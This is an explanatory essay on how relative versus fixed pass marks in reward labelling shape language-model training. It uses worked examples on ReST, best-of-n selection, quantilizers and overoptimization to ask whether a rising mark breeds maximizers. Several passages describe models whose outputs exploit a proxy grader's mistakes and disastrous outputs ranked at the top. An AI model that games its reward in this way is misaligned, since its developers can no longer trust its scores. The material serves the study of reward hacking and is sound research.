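# Relative and absolute standards in reward labels, and whether a rising pass mark trains models to maximize

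## How outputs are graded in training, and what "good enough" would mean

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. In the second stage, called post-training, the model writes answers, and developers grade them and adjust the model to make highly graded answers more likely. A grade can follow an absolute standard, such as a minimum score fixed in advance, or a relative standard, such as ranking among the best few of several answers. As the model improves, the relative standard becomes harder to meet, while the minimum score stays the same.

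The difference between relative and absolute standards interests people who work on AI safety because of a long-standing worry about maximizers, agents that prefer any higher-scoring option however good their present one is. A pass mark that keeps rising could train a model to become a maximizer, depending on how the grading works and what training does to the model.

### Ten answers under two rules

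Suppose a model writes ten answers to one prompt and a grader scores each from 0 to 100. The scores are 42, 48, 55, 58, 61, 66, 69, 73, 78 and 84. One developer labels an answer good if it scores at least 70. Another labels the best three good, whatever they score. Both developers label the same three answers good, so nobody could tell from this batch alone which rule each one used.

After more training, ten new answers to the same prompt might score 91, 92, 93, 93, 94, 95, 96, 97, 98 and 99. All ten are good under the at-least-70 rule, but seven still fail under the best-three rule. One of those seven scored 96, though 73 was enough earlier. The best-three rule's pass mark, the lowest reward that counts as good, has in effect risen from 73 to 97 without anyone deciding to raise it.

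### The training loop

The labels matter because developers feed them back into the model. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, describe a simple version of the procedure, which they tried on machine translation. It has four steps:

1. Sample. The model writes several outputs y for each prompt x. The usual name for the model in training is the policy, written π(y | x), the probability that it produces y when given x.
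2. Score. A grader assigns each output a number, the reward R(x, y).
3. Label. An output gets F = 1 if its reward exceeds the pass mark τ, and F = 0 otherwise.
4. Update. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average of F · log π(y | x), which makes the passing outputs more probable.

The new policy then produces new outputs, and the cycle repeats. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), a paper on training language models to work together, uses an adapted form of this loop. Other methods differ mainly in the last step. Many make failing outputs less likely as well as making passing ones more likely, and some use the batch's average to calculate how strongly to adjust them.

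The update formula explains part of the ten-answer case. When every answer passes, the model trains on its own unfiltered output. Because probabilities must sum to one, the pulls toward different outputs cancel on average over the model's own samples, though a finite batch still changes the model slightly by chance. Under the best-three rule, the pulls do not cancel if the three winners differ systematically from the seven losers.

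### Proxy rewards, KL divergence and overoptimization

The reward is nearly always a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. It often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

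The scoring model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 50 points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 70 has no meaning until someone fixes the scale. The best-three rule needs only the order of the answers, so it works without a fixed scale. This is a practical reason to grade relatively, unrelated to wanting a model that maximizes.

Developers often keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, the reference model π₀, and track how far the policy has moved from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

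KL(π, π₀) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model would rarely write. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence from a model's original distribution when the best of n outputs is always chosen. This gives 1.4 nats for the best of 10 outputs and about 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

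Many training recipes subtract a penalty for this drift, so that the policy maximizes the average of R minus β · KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. This practice is becoming less common. In *Lecture 10*, on regularization, Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 left out the penalty, and adds that rewards from automatic checks are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

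Overoptimization means that the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured it without paying for human judgments by using a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and then optimized against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty's). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond that point stronger selection on the proxy lowers the gold score of the chosen answers.

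How far a developer can usefully optimize against a proxy depends on the proxy's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the maximum useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, so ten times as much preference data adds roughly 2.3 nats. They support the theory with experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons.

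Grader error makes the climb from 73 to 97 look less like progress than the scores suggest. Suppose true quality and the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. In that case, by a result that Gao and colleagues derive, the share of a score difference that reflects true quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

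For the first ten answers, which range from 42 to 84, the share is about 97 per cent. For the later ten, which range from 91 to 99, it is about 37 per cent, so the best-three rule would by then be selecting mostly on the grader's mistakes. This toy calculation cannot explain the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues observed. As they point out, noise of this kind makes selection less effective but cannot by itself lower true quality. The fall must have some further cause, such as errors with a different distribution or a proxy that stops tracking quality at the extremes.

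### Fixed marks, frozen comparisons and moving comparisons

Relative grading does not always mean a rising mark. It depends on where the comparison outputs come from. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace an output's reward with its percentile among outputs of the reference model:

percentile of y = the probability that an output drawn from π₀ scores no higher than y

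This is a relative standard with a frozen comparison set. Because the reference model never changes, the score needed for a given percentile on a given prompt is fixed. In the ten-answer case, a frozen version of the best-three rule would pass any new answer that at least matched the third-best of the original ten. That is a fixed mark of 73, and all ten of the later answers clear it. Unlike a flat 70, this kind of mark is usefully lower on prompts where the reference model scored poorly and higher where it scored well.

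A moving comparison set, such as the one in the original best-three rule, consists of outputs from the current policy, so each improvement in the policy raises the pass mark for the next round.

In a hybrid approach, the mark is a number that developers raise by hand. Gulcehre and colleagues scaled their translation rewards to between 0 and 1, then filtered with successive marks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. On some datasets they used fewer steps and skipped the lowest marks. Each increase left a smaller and better set of translations, and they fine-tuned the policy on each set before moving to the next. Their algorithm also requires the first mark to be above the average reward of the outputs just sampled, so it depends on the current policy's performance. People still decide when to stop raising the mark, and Gulcehre and colleagues found that the suitable number of steps varied between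 datasets.

| Rule | Pass mark, first batch | Pass mark, later batch | Later answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: at least 70 | 70 | 70 | 10 of 10 |
| Frozen: match the third-best original answer | 73 | 73 | 10 of 10 |
| Moving: best three of the current ten | 73 | 97 | 3 of 10 |
| Raised by hand from 70 to 95 | 70 | 95 | 5 of 10 |

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) applies the sample-and-filter loop to mathematics and programming problems with a reward that takes only two values. An answer that receives the higher value meets the strictest pass mark this reward allows.

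### Satisficers, maximizers and quantilizers

The idea of an agent that settles for enough comes from the economist Herbert Simon. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Simon points out that even if a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, the seller may never see those two offers side by side. Offers can arrive one at a time, each to accept or refuse before the next, so the seller can take the first one that is good enough. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), calls this satisficing. The decision maker has an aspiration level, searches until an option meets it, and stops. A maximizer would keep preferring a better option whenever one was available.

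In Simon's account, an agent whose pass mark moves can still be a satisficer. Its aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, and Simon allowed that in the long run its choices might even match optimal ones, once the effort of searching is counted. The agent is a satisficer because each search has a mark it can meet, and it stops searching when it meets that mark. The best-three rule has no such mark, since seven of the ten answers in a batch fail however good they are.

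Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed something in between, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building such an agent, calls this fraction q. At q = 0.1 the agent picks from the best tenth, and at q = 0 it is a maximizer. Picking at random limits how much danger the agent can add to that of the base distribution, provided people have reason to trust that distribution.

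That proviso matters for training on percentiles. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a post about models that learn from their own recorded attempts, compares the possible targets. Asking the model for one unchanging reward makes it look like a satisficer. Asking for, say, the 95th percentile of the rewards seen so far makes it a quantilizer, and favouring outputs in proportion to the exponential of their reward comes closer to plain optimization. But the post's author acknowledged, in a comment under *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, that the 95th percentile drifts upward because the model's attempts go back into its training data. Taylor's limit on danger is relative to the base distribution, so if that distribution moves toward whatever scored well last time, the limit is relative to a distribution nobody has vetted.

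### Two questions about stopping

One question is whether training keeps pushing the model toward higher reward as it improves, or stops pushing. The grading rule and the spread of scores are mostly enough to work this out. Another question is whether the trained model, given a choice, takes a good option and stops or keeps looking for a better one. Answering that requires evidence about the model's behavior or internals, because it can't be calculated from the labels.

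A model need not become a maximizer just because its training keeps raising the standard. Suppose a breeder keeps the fastest three foals of every ten. The standard rises with each generation and has no natural end, but no horse needs to want to be faster. Likewise, each training update makes some outputs more probable, and a model can improve by writing better first drafts, without comparing alternatives or keeping an internal tally of reward.

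The forum post *Generative, Episodic Objectives for Safe AI* makes a similar distinction. It argues that reinforcement learning algorithms use each episode to improve later ones, but the model itself receives no training signal to care how it does in later episodes. The argument is based on the form of the training signal, not on experiments. A model could still come to care about later episodes without being trained to.

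Even if the training loop stops, the model it produces may not settle for a good enough answer. Take two models under the at-least-70 rule, one that stops at any answer above 70 and one that aims for 99. Both pass every time, so the labels don't push training to turn the second into the first. MIRI describes a related objection to satisficing agents, that such an agent might build a maximizer because maximizing can be a very effective way to get over a threshold. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* concedes a similar gap in its own proposal, since choosing the target reward carefully leaves open whether the trained model has acquired goals that differ from the target.

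## How a percentile pass mark rises from round to round

The best-three rule's mark rose from 73 to 97 only because the example supplied the later scores. In general, how far a percentile mark rises depends on how training uses the labels. The easiest case to work out is a new policy that reproduces the passing outputs exactly. Real training is less exact. A theorem from black-box optimization (the search for high-scoring inputs to a function one can only query) covers part of the difference.

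### Keeping the top fraction exactly

Take one prompt and a starting policy π₀, and suppose that no two outputs get the same reward. The developer finds the mark τ₁ that a fraction q of the outputs reach, throws the rest away, and trains a new policy to produce the kept outputs in their original proportions. The new policy is

π₁(y) = π₀(y) / q if R(y) ≥ τ₁, and 0 otherwise

Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to one again. The second round starts from π₁ and keeps its best fraction q, so each survivor's probability grows by another factor of 1/q. After k rounds,

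πₖ(y) = π₀(y) / qᵏ if y is in the top qᵏ of π₀, and 0 otherwise

Three rounds at q = 0.1 therefore give the same policy as one round that keeps only the best thousandth of π₀'s outputs. The policy never produces anything that π₀ could not have produced, but outputs that were very rare under π₀ become common.

The KL divergence follows directly. Every output that πₖ can still produce is exactly 1/qᵏ times as probable as it was at the start. The logarithm of that ratio is the same for all of them, so it equals its own average:

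KL(πₖ, π₀) = k · ln(1/q)

At q = 0.1 each round adds 2.30 nats. The total grows without limit as long as some outputs still score higher than others.

Now suppose the developer fixes the mark at T instead. The first round keeps the outputs that reach T, and the divergence becomes

KL(π₁, π₀) = ln(1 / P(R ≥ T)), with the probability P taken under π₀

In the second round every output passes, so the policy and the divergence stay as they were.

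If rewards under π₀ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, standard formulas for the upper tail of the bell curve give these values for q = 0.1 and for a mark fixed at 1.28:

| Round | Moving mark | Mean reward, moving mark | KL, moving mark | Mean reward, fixed mark | KL, fixed mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 2.30 | 1.75 | 2.30 |
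| 2 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 4.61 | 1.75 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 3.37 | 6.91 | 1.75 | 2.30 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 4.95 | 13.82 | 1.75 | 2.30 |

The two rules first give different results in the second round, when the developer with the moving pass mark discards nine tenths of a set of outputs that had all just passed.

A fixed mark can move the policy as far in one round as the percentile rule does in three. With T at 3.09, one round moves it 6.91 nats, provided the developer can find the one output in a thousand that passes. The distance under a fixed mark also varies between prompts. It is 0.69 nats where the starting policy already passes half the time, and 6.91 where it passes one time in a thousand. A percentile rule moves the policy 2.30 nats on every prompt in every round, including prompts where the answers were already excellent.

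### Equal steps in rarity, unequal steps in reward

The mark in the table rises by 1.04 in the second round, 0.76 in the third and only 0.49 in the sixth, while the KL divergence keeps growing by the same amount. To see why, it helps to measure a reward by how rarely the starting policy achieves it:

rarity of r = −ln P(R ≥ r), with the probability taken under π₀

On this scale the mark after k rounds always stands at k · ln(1/q), whatever the reward measures. The upper tail of the reward distribution determines how much extra reward each step of rarity buys. Four simple tails, all with q = 0.1, give very different climbs:

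| Rewards under π₀ | Mark after rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.90, 0.99, 0.999 |
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.30, 4.61, 6.91 |
| Heavy tail, P(R ≥ r) = 1/r² for r of at least 1 | 3.16, 10, 31.6 |

In the ideal loop, the training pressure stays the same even when the mark levels off, because each round still makes the surviving outputs ten times as probable. The mark levels off because the reward has become harder to raise, but a developer could easily conclude that the pressure has eased.

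Cutting off the lower part of an exponential distribution leaves a distribution of the same shape, shifted upward. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) uses this property to simplify its proofs, converting any continuous distribution to the exponential one by a change of variable. The paper studies a statistical method that uses the percentile loop to estimate the probability of events too rare to observe by plain simulation, such as certain transitions in molecular dynamics.

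The method starts with a set of simulated cases, discards the few that score lowest, and replaces them with new cases that score above that cutoff. It repeats this until the cutoff passes a target score. If each round discards 10 of 100 cases and the cutoff takes J rounds to reach the target, the estimated probability that a case passes the target is 0.9ᴶ, apart from a small correction for the final round. At that rate, a one-in-a-billion event takes about 197 rounds to reach.

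Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within a relative error of 10 per cent would take about 100 billion plain simulations. With a rising pass mark, the formula that Bréhier and colleagues derive for large n gives about 45,000, not counting the computation needed for sorting.

The same arithmetic makes repeated selection attractive in training. Drawing one output from the best millionth of a model's distribution takes about a million samples. Six rounds at q = 0.1 take about ten samples per kept output in each round, or sixty altogether, plus six training runs. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that quantilizing can compete with using bigger models, because strict selection needs so many samples for what it gains. Retraining between rounds removes the need for most of those samples, and with it a practical limit on how strict the selection becomes.

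All of this assumes that someone can draw exact samples from above the current level, which Bréhier and colleagues call "a severe limitation" in practice. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) describes a workable substitute, which sets the level at a quantile of the current scores, then changes each surviving case at random and cancels any change that would take it below the level. Language model training usually has no such check on the new policy. The model generalizes from a finite sample of winners, and some of its new outputs will fall below the mark the winners met.

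### Rewards rewritten as ranks

Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, study what happens when the refit is only approximate. Their framework, information-geometric optimization, covers several established search methods. All of them keep a probability distribution over candidate solutions, sample from it, and shift it toward the better samples. In the original notation a lower score is better. With the sign reversed to match rewards, the central idea is to replace the reward of an output y with a weight that depends on its rank under the current policy:

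u(y) = the probability that an output from the current policy scores higher than y

W(y) = w(u(y)), where w never increases as u grows

The best possible output has u = 0 and the median output has u = 0.5. The usual choice for w is truncation, which gives equal weight to the top fraction q and none to the rest:

w(u) = 1/q if u ≤ q, and 0 otherwise

Tied outputs each get the average of the weights for the ranks they occupy. The best-three rule is truncation with q = 0.3. It gave a weight of 3.33 to the answer that scored 73 in the first batch and zero to the answer that scored 96 in the later batch.

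Ollivier and colleagues prefer ranks for two reasons. A few extreme scores can distort an average of raw rewards, and ranks stay the same under any transformation that preserves order, so it makes no difference whether the grader reports R or R³.

When a policy's outputs are ranked against each other, their average weight is exactly 1 whatever the policy, because a fraction q of them always gets weight 1/q and the rest get 0. An algorithm that tried to raise this average while the comparison set moved with the policy could not do so. Ollivier and colleagues call this a paradox and write that after any improvement, "previously good points do not seem so good any more".

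The algorithm holds the comparison set fixed during each step. The step raises the average weight, measured against the old policy. The algorithm then ranks everything again under the new policy, which brings the average back to 1. The pass mark is therefore fixed within each round and moves between rounds. Because of this reset, the average rank-based score is the same after a hundred rounds as at the start, so a developer needs the raw rewards or a frozen comparison set to see whether the policy has improved.

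### Why the mark never falls

Two policies could in principle each look like an improvement when judged by the other's ranking. A series of steps that each improve on the previous policy may therefore produce no overall improvement. Akimoto and Ollivier (2013) point out this problem in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* and prove that it can't happen with truncation weights, because the pass mark never gets worse. Ollivier and colleagues had shown this for infinitely small steps, and the 2013 theorem covers steps of practical size.

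The step size δ lies between 0 and 1. In the version of the algorithm used for the proof, the new policy is the best fit to a mixture, with a share 1 − δ of the old policy's ordinary outputs and a share δ of outputs from its top fraction q. At δ = 1 the policy refits entirely to the winners, which is the rule of an older search technique called the cross-entropy method. The theorem says that the reward reached by the top fraction q of outputs is at least as high after each step as before it, under these conditions:

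- The weights are truncation weights with a fixed q between 0 and 1.
- The step size is above 0 and at most 1.
- The fit is exact and has a single best solution. Exponential families, which include normal distributions and independent coin flips, have this property. For them the result carries over to the main algorithm too, if its parameters are the averages of certain statistics, such as the mean and the mean square for a normal distribution.
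- The algorithm sees the whole distribution. With a finite sample from an exponential family, the probability of improvement approaches one as the sample grows, provided that the exact step would have changed the policy.

The pass mark can stay the same only if the policy has stopped changing or some of the new outputs score exactly at the old mark. Such ties are common when the reward takes only a few values.

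The proof starts from the fact that the old policy is the best possible fit to its own ordinary outputs. A new policy that fits the mixture better must therefore fit the winners better, which means it gives them a higher average log-probability than the old policy did. Because the logarithm is concave, the winners' total probability must then have risen above q. More than a fraction q of the new policy's outputs reach the old mark, so the new mark, which only a fraction q reach, must be at least as high.

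Smaller training steps make the pass mark rise more slowly, but it still rises. Suppose training reproduces the mixture exactly, with q = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. Each round then multiplies the probability of the winners by 0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 1.9 instead of 10. If rewards are normally distributed, the mark rises from 1.28 to 1.62 to 1.92, and its rarity grows by 0.64 nats per round instead of 2.30.

### What the theorem leaves open

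The theorem gives a direction, with no speed and no destination. Akimoto and Ollivier do derive a minimum for the progress in one step. The probability that the new policy reaches the old mark is at least

q · exp( ((1 − δ)/δ) · KL(old policy, new policy) )

With q = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.1 nats, at least 11.05 per cent of the new outputs reach a mark that 10 per cent of the previous outputs reached. At δ = 1 the exponent is zero, so the formula guarantees only that a fraction q of the new outputs reach the old mark, even though in the ideal loop all of them do. Akimoto and Ollivier warn that a search can converge too early on a poor solution, even if the mark rises at every step until then.

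Language model training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. A neural network isn't an exponential family, gradient descent doesn't find an exact best fit, and developers often compare only a handful of answers per prompt. The small samples matter because, as Akimoto and Ollivier explain, an algorithm that takes small steps with few samples behaves on average as if it used different weights, which their theorem doesn't cover.

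Still, the last part of the proof needs much less than an exact fit. Any update that raises the average log-probability of the whole top fraction will keep the mark from falling, however the developer carried it out. The average must cover the whole fraction because a model that memorizes the particular winners it saw may become worse at producing other answers of the same quality. The average across many prompts can also rise while some prompts get worse, and the mark may fall on those prompts. It seems reasonable to expect a percentile mark to rise during successful training, but developers would need to measure whether it does on any given prompt.

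The average score can fall while the pass mark rises. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that when scores are noisy, repeatedly refocusing on the top percentage optimizes a quantile, not the expected score. Suppose half of a policy's answers are cautious and always score 60. The other half are bold and, by luck alone, score 100 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The average score is 40. The top tenth consists entirely of lucky bold answers. A model trained on them can learn to always answer boldly, but it will still score 100 only one time in five, so its average falls to 20. The mark for the top tenth stays at 100, as the theorem requires.

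### The quantilizer's guarantee and its decay

The ideal loop is mathematically the same as Taylor's quantilizer, with π₀ as the trusted base distribution. The quantilizer's safety depends on the fact that an outcome with probability p under the base has probability at most p/q under the quantilizer. Its probability under the quantilizer is exactly p/q if the outcome lies wholly within the top fraction q, and zero if it lies wholly below the mark. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) gives a proof that also covers actions exactly at the mark.

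The bound on single outcomes also limits expected cost. As MIRI summarizes Taylor's result, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. No other strategy held to the same limit achieves a higher expected score.

When each round takes the previous round's policy as its base, the factors multiply, so after k rounds the bound relative to the original distribution is p/qᵏ. Suppose the original model would write a disastrous output one time in a million, and q = 0.1. The bound on that output's probability is one in 100,000 after the first round, one in 1,000 after the third, and 1 after the sixth, at which point it no longer limits the risk. This happens even though each round raises the risk to at most ten times that of the round before. Six rounds at q = 0.1 amount to a single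 quantilizer with q set to one millionth, and further rounds bring the distribution of outputs closer to a maximizer's.

The worst case is plausible if the reward is a flawed proxy, because outputs that exploit a grader's mistakes are likely to rank near the top. The disastrous output's probability reaches 1 only if the grader ranks it at the very top. If the grader ranks it low, the first round eliminates it.

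Carey's version of the guarantee shows what this costs in performance. Suppose true performance equals the proxy reward minus some hidden loss, which is never negative and averages at most L under the base distribution. A quantilizer's average true performance is then at least its average proxy reward minus L/q. With normally distributed rewards, q = 0.1 and L = 0.01, repeated rounds give:

| Rounds | Highest possible probability of the one-in-a-million output | Mean proxy reward | Guaranteed mean true performance |
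|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | −6.63 |
| 6 | 1 | 4.95 | −9,995 |

The guarantee barely improves in the second round and disappears in the third. It is only a lower limit, so actual performance could be far better if the hidden losses lie elsewhere. With the mark fixed at 1.28, the guarantee would stay at 1.65 no matter how many rounds followed.

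Other reward distributions only delay the collapse. The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains that, for a single quantilizer, the possible loss grows in proportion to 1/q as q shrinks, and the proxy reward could grow as fast only if its average under the base distribution were infinite. In the repeated loop, the possible loss grows tenfold each round, so it eventually exceeds even the heavy-tailed reward in the earlier table, whose mark rises by a factor of only 3.16 per round.

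The guarantee also depends on which actions the base distribution makes likely. The post argues that teachers may forget to penalize some possible failures, but should remember to penalize the mistakes they often make themselves. Losses are then limited for the actions that hold most of the base distribution's probability. Nothing limits the losses from actions the base never takes, which is a problem for retrained models because they can generalize to outputs that the original would practically never write. Carey adds that if the hidden part of performance can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation of the base keeps any guarantee.

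Carey's experiments suggest that the guarantee predicts results poorly, at least for a single round of selection. They compared quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, with conventional reinforcement learning agents, which maximized a flawed proxy. The quantilizers had higher true performance in all three simulated tasks. The strictest quantilizer, at q = 0.01, also did substantially better than imitation of all the demonstrations in a task called Hopper, where the proxy rewarded leaning forward. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied.

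MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the same multiplication happens across decisions. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes two separate decisions can make a pair of actions 100 times as likely as the base would, even if the base never changes. If an agent is trained on percentile grades for each of its steps, the likelihood of some sequences of actions could grow both across decisions and from one training round to the next.

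A comment under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the possibility that a gradual climb is safer than a single jump. The commenter, who wrote the earlier post on online generative modeling, suggests asking a model for the work of "a pretty good biologist" and letting the standard for "pretty good" drift upward as the model trains on its own outputs, but doesn't know whether this would be safer. The quantilizers post's author considers it better than asking directly for superhuman work, but thinks a continuous path could still lead from an ordinary human level to a very dangerous model.

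In the ideal loop, six small selections produce the same distribution as one large one, so the only advantage of going gradually is that people can look at the outputs between rounds. The disastrous output that began at one in a million could be as common as one in a thousand after three rounds. About 3,000 samples would then give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, compared with about 3 million at the start. These checks help only if the people doing them can recognize a bad output that the grader has ranked among the best.

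## What repeated selection converges to, and what halts it

In the ideal loop, a pass mark set at a percentile keeps rising as long as some outputs score higher than others. Real loops can stall because the model's outputs become too similar to select among, or because something keeps the model close to its starting point. How well each of these halts the loop depends on what the loop is converging to.

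### One pick from K samples

A selection loop can start without any developer choosing a pass mark. The image generator Midjourney shows four images for each request, and the user asks for a larger version of one of them. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects these enlarged images, and later models can train on it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out where such a loop ends up. Each round has three steps:

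1. The current policy πₜ produces K samples.
2. A chooser picks one. The chance of picking sample x is e^R(x) divided by the sum of e^R over all K samples, so better samples win more often but not always.
3. The next policy trains only on the picks and, in the ideal case, reproduces their distribution exactly.

One round multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that depends on its competition:

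πₜ₊₁(x) = πₜ(x) · H(x), where H(x) is K times the average chance that x wins against K − 1 other samples from πₜ

H(x) can never exceed K, so with four candidates no output becomes more than four times as probable in one round. As K grows very large, H(x) approaches

e^R(x) / (the average of e^R under πₜ)

The average in the denominator acts as a moving standard. Suppose half of a model's outputs have reward 0 and half have reward 1. With very many candidates, the first round multiplies the probability of the better outputs by 1.46, which raises their share from 50 to 73 per cent. Once their share reaches 95 per cent, the multiplier is only 1.03, because they are now compared mostly with each other. With two candidates (K = 2), the first round raises their share only to 62 per cent.

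In the many-candidates case, t rounds multiply each output's original probability by e^(t · R(x)), then rescale so the probabilities add up to one. The policy that maximizes the average of R minus β · KL(π, π₀) has the same form, with e^(R(x)/β) as the multiplier. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that t rounds of picking and retraining give the same policy as one KL-regularized maximization with β = 1/t. The loop contains no KL penalty, but it behaves as if it had one that weakens each round, from a weight of 1 after the first round to 1/100 after the hundredth.

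For any K of at least 2, they also prove a minimum gain per round:

average of e^R under πₜ₊₁ ≥ average of e^R under πₜ + ((K − 1)/K) · (variance of e^R under πₜ) / e^R*

Here R* is the highest reward level the starting policy could reach. In the example with two reward levels and K = 2, the lemma guarantees a gain of 0.14 in the first round, and the actual gain is 0.20. The average can't exceed e^R*, so the gains must approach zero, and so must the variance. If the starting policy gives the outputs at level R* any probability, the loop converges to those outputs alone, in their original proportions.

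So the loop keeps variety among outputs that tie for the best reward. Ferbach and colleagues used this property in a small experiment where the reward was the same everywhere within a fixed distance of a target point. Their theorem predicts that the model will spread over that whole region rather than collapse to its centre.

For a language model, "the highest level the starting policy could reach" rules out very little, because the model gives nearly every string some probability, including strings that fool the grader. In the many-candidates formula, an output that starts with a probability of one in a billion and has a reward 1 higher than every other output becomes as likely as all the others combined after about 21 rounds. With finite samples, though, the chooser can't pick an output that the model never writes, so the real loop may settle far below R*.

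The image experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 images and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to generating aeroplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. This reward didn't specify a class, but the class proportions still became increasingly unequal because the classifier gave some classes higher confidence than others.

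### A bell curve that narrows

By the lemma, progress depends on the spread of rewards, and a calculation shows how quickly that spread can run out. Suppose rewards start out normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each round keeps the top tenth and fits a new normal distribution to their mean and standard deviation.

The winners' mean is 1.75 and their standard deviation is 0.41. The second round is therefore a copy of the first at 0.41 of the scale, so it gains only 0.72, and the third gains 0.30. The gains form a geometric series:

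total progress = 1.75 / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 2.98 starting standard deviations (2.98 comes from the unrounded values)

If something restores the standard deviation to 1 after every round, each round gains the full 1.75. The table compares both cases with the exact loop, which reproduces the winners without refitting a bell curve.

| Round | Mean, refitted | Standard deviation, refitted | Mean, spread restored | Mean, exact loop |
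|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.41 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 0.17 | 3.51 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 0.07 | 5.26 | 3.37 |
| 6 | 2.97 | 0.005 | 10.53 | 4.95 |
| Limit | 2.98 | 0 | none | none |

The refitted policy falls behind the exact loop because a bell curve can't copy the long upper tail of the winners. Its pass mark still rises every round, as Akimoto and Ollivier's theorem requires, but never exceeds 2.98, which is the kind of premature convergence they warn about.

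As in the exact loop, the training pressure continues after the reward levels off. Each late round still adds about 0.89 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy, nearly all of it because the policy keeps losing variety.

With the spread restored, six rounds raise the average output to a level that the starting policy would reach less than once in 10²⁵ attempts. Six rounds of the exact loop raise it only to the level of the starting policy's best millionth. Restoring the spread keeps selection from slowing down. If outputs with such high rewards exist and the model can find them, it also leads the policy to outputs for which the original distribution provides no evidence about safety.

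### Entropy in language models

Researchers usually track how varied a language model's outputs are by measuring entropy, the average of −log π(y | x), often calculated per token (a word or piece of a word). Entropy is zero when the model always writes the same thing.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models with three reinforcement learning methods and no KL penalty. Within the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gains. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between entropy H and test performance with

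performance = b − a · e^H

where a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. On this account the model trades entropy for performance, and when H reaches zero it has nothing left to trade and stops at b − a. With constants fitted on the first 36 steps, the formula predicted the next 200 with an error of about 1 per cent.

Entropy usually declines because training mostly raises the probability of outputs that were already likely, which narrows the distribution. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives the change in entropy from the correlation between an output's log-probability and its advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected. A capable model's likely answers tend to be its good ones, so the correlation is usually positive and entropy falls. Raising the probability of rare outputs widens the distribution, so entropy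 would rise if rewards went mostly to unlikely answers, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out.

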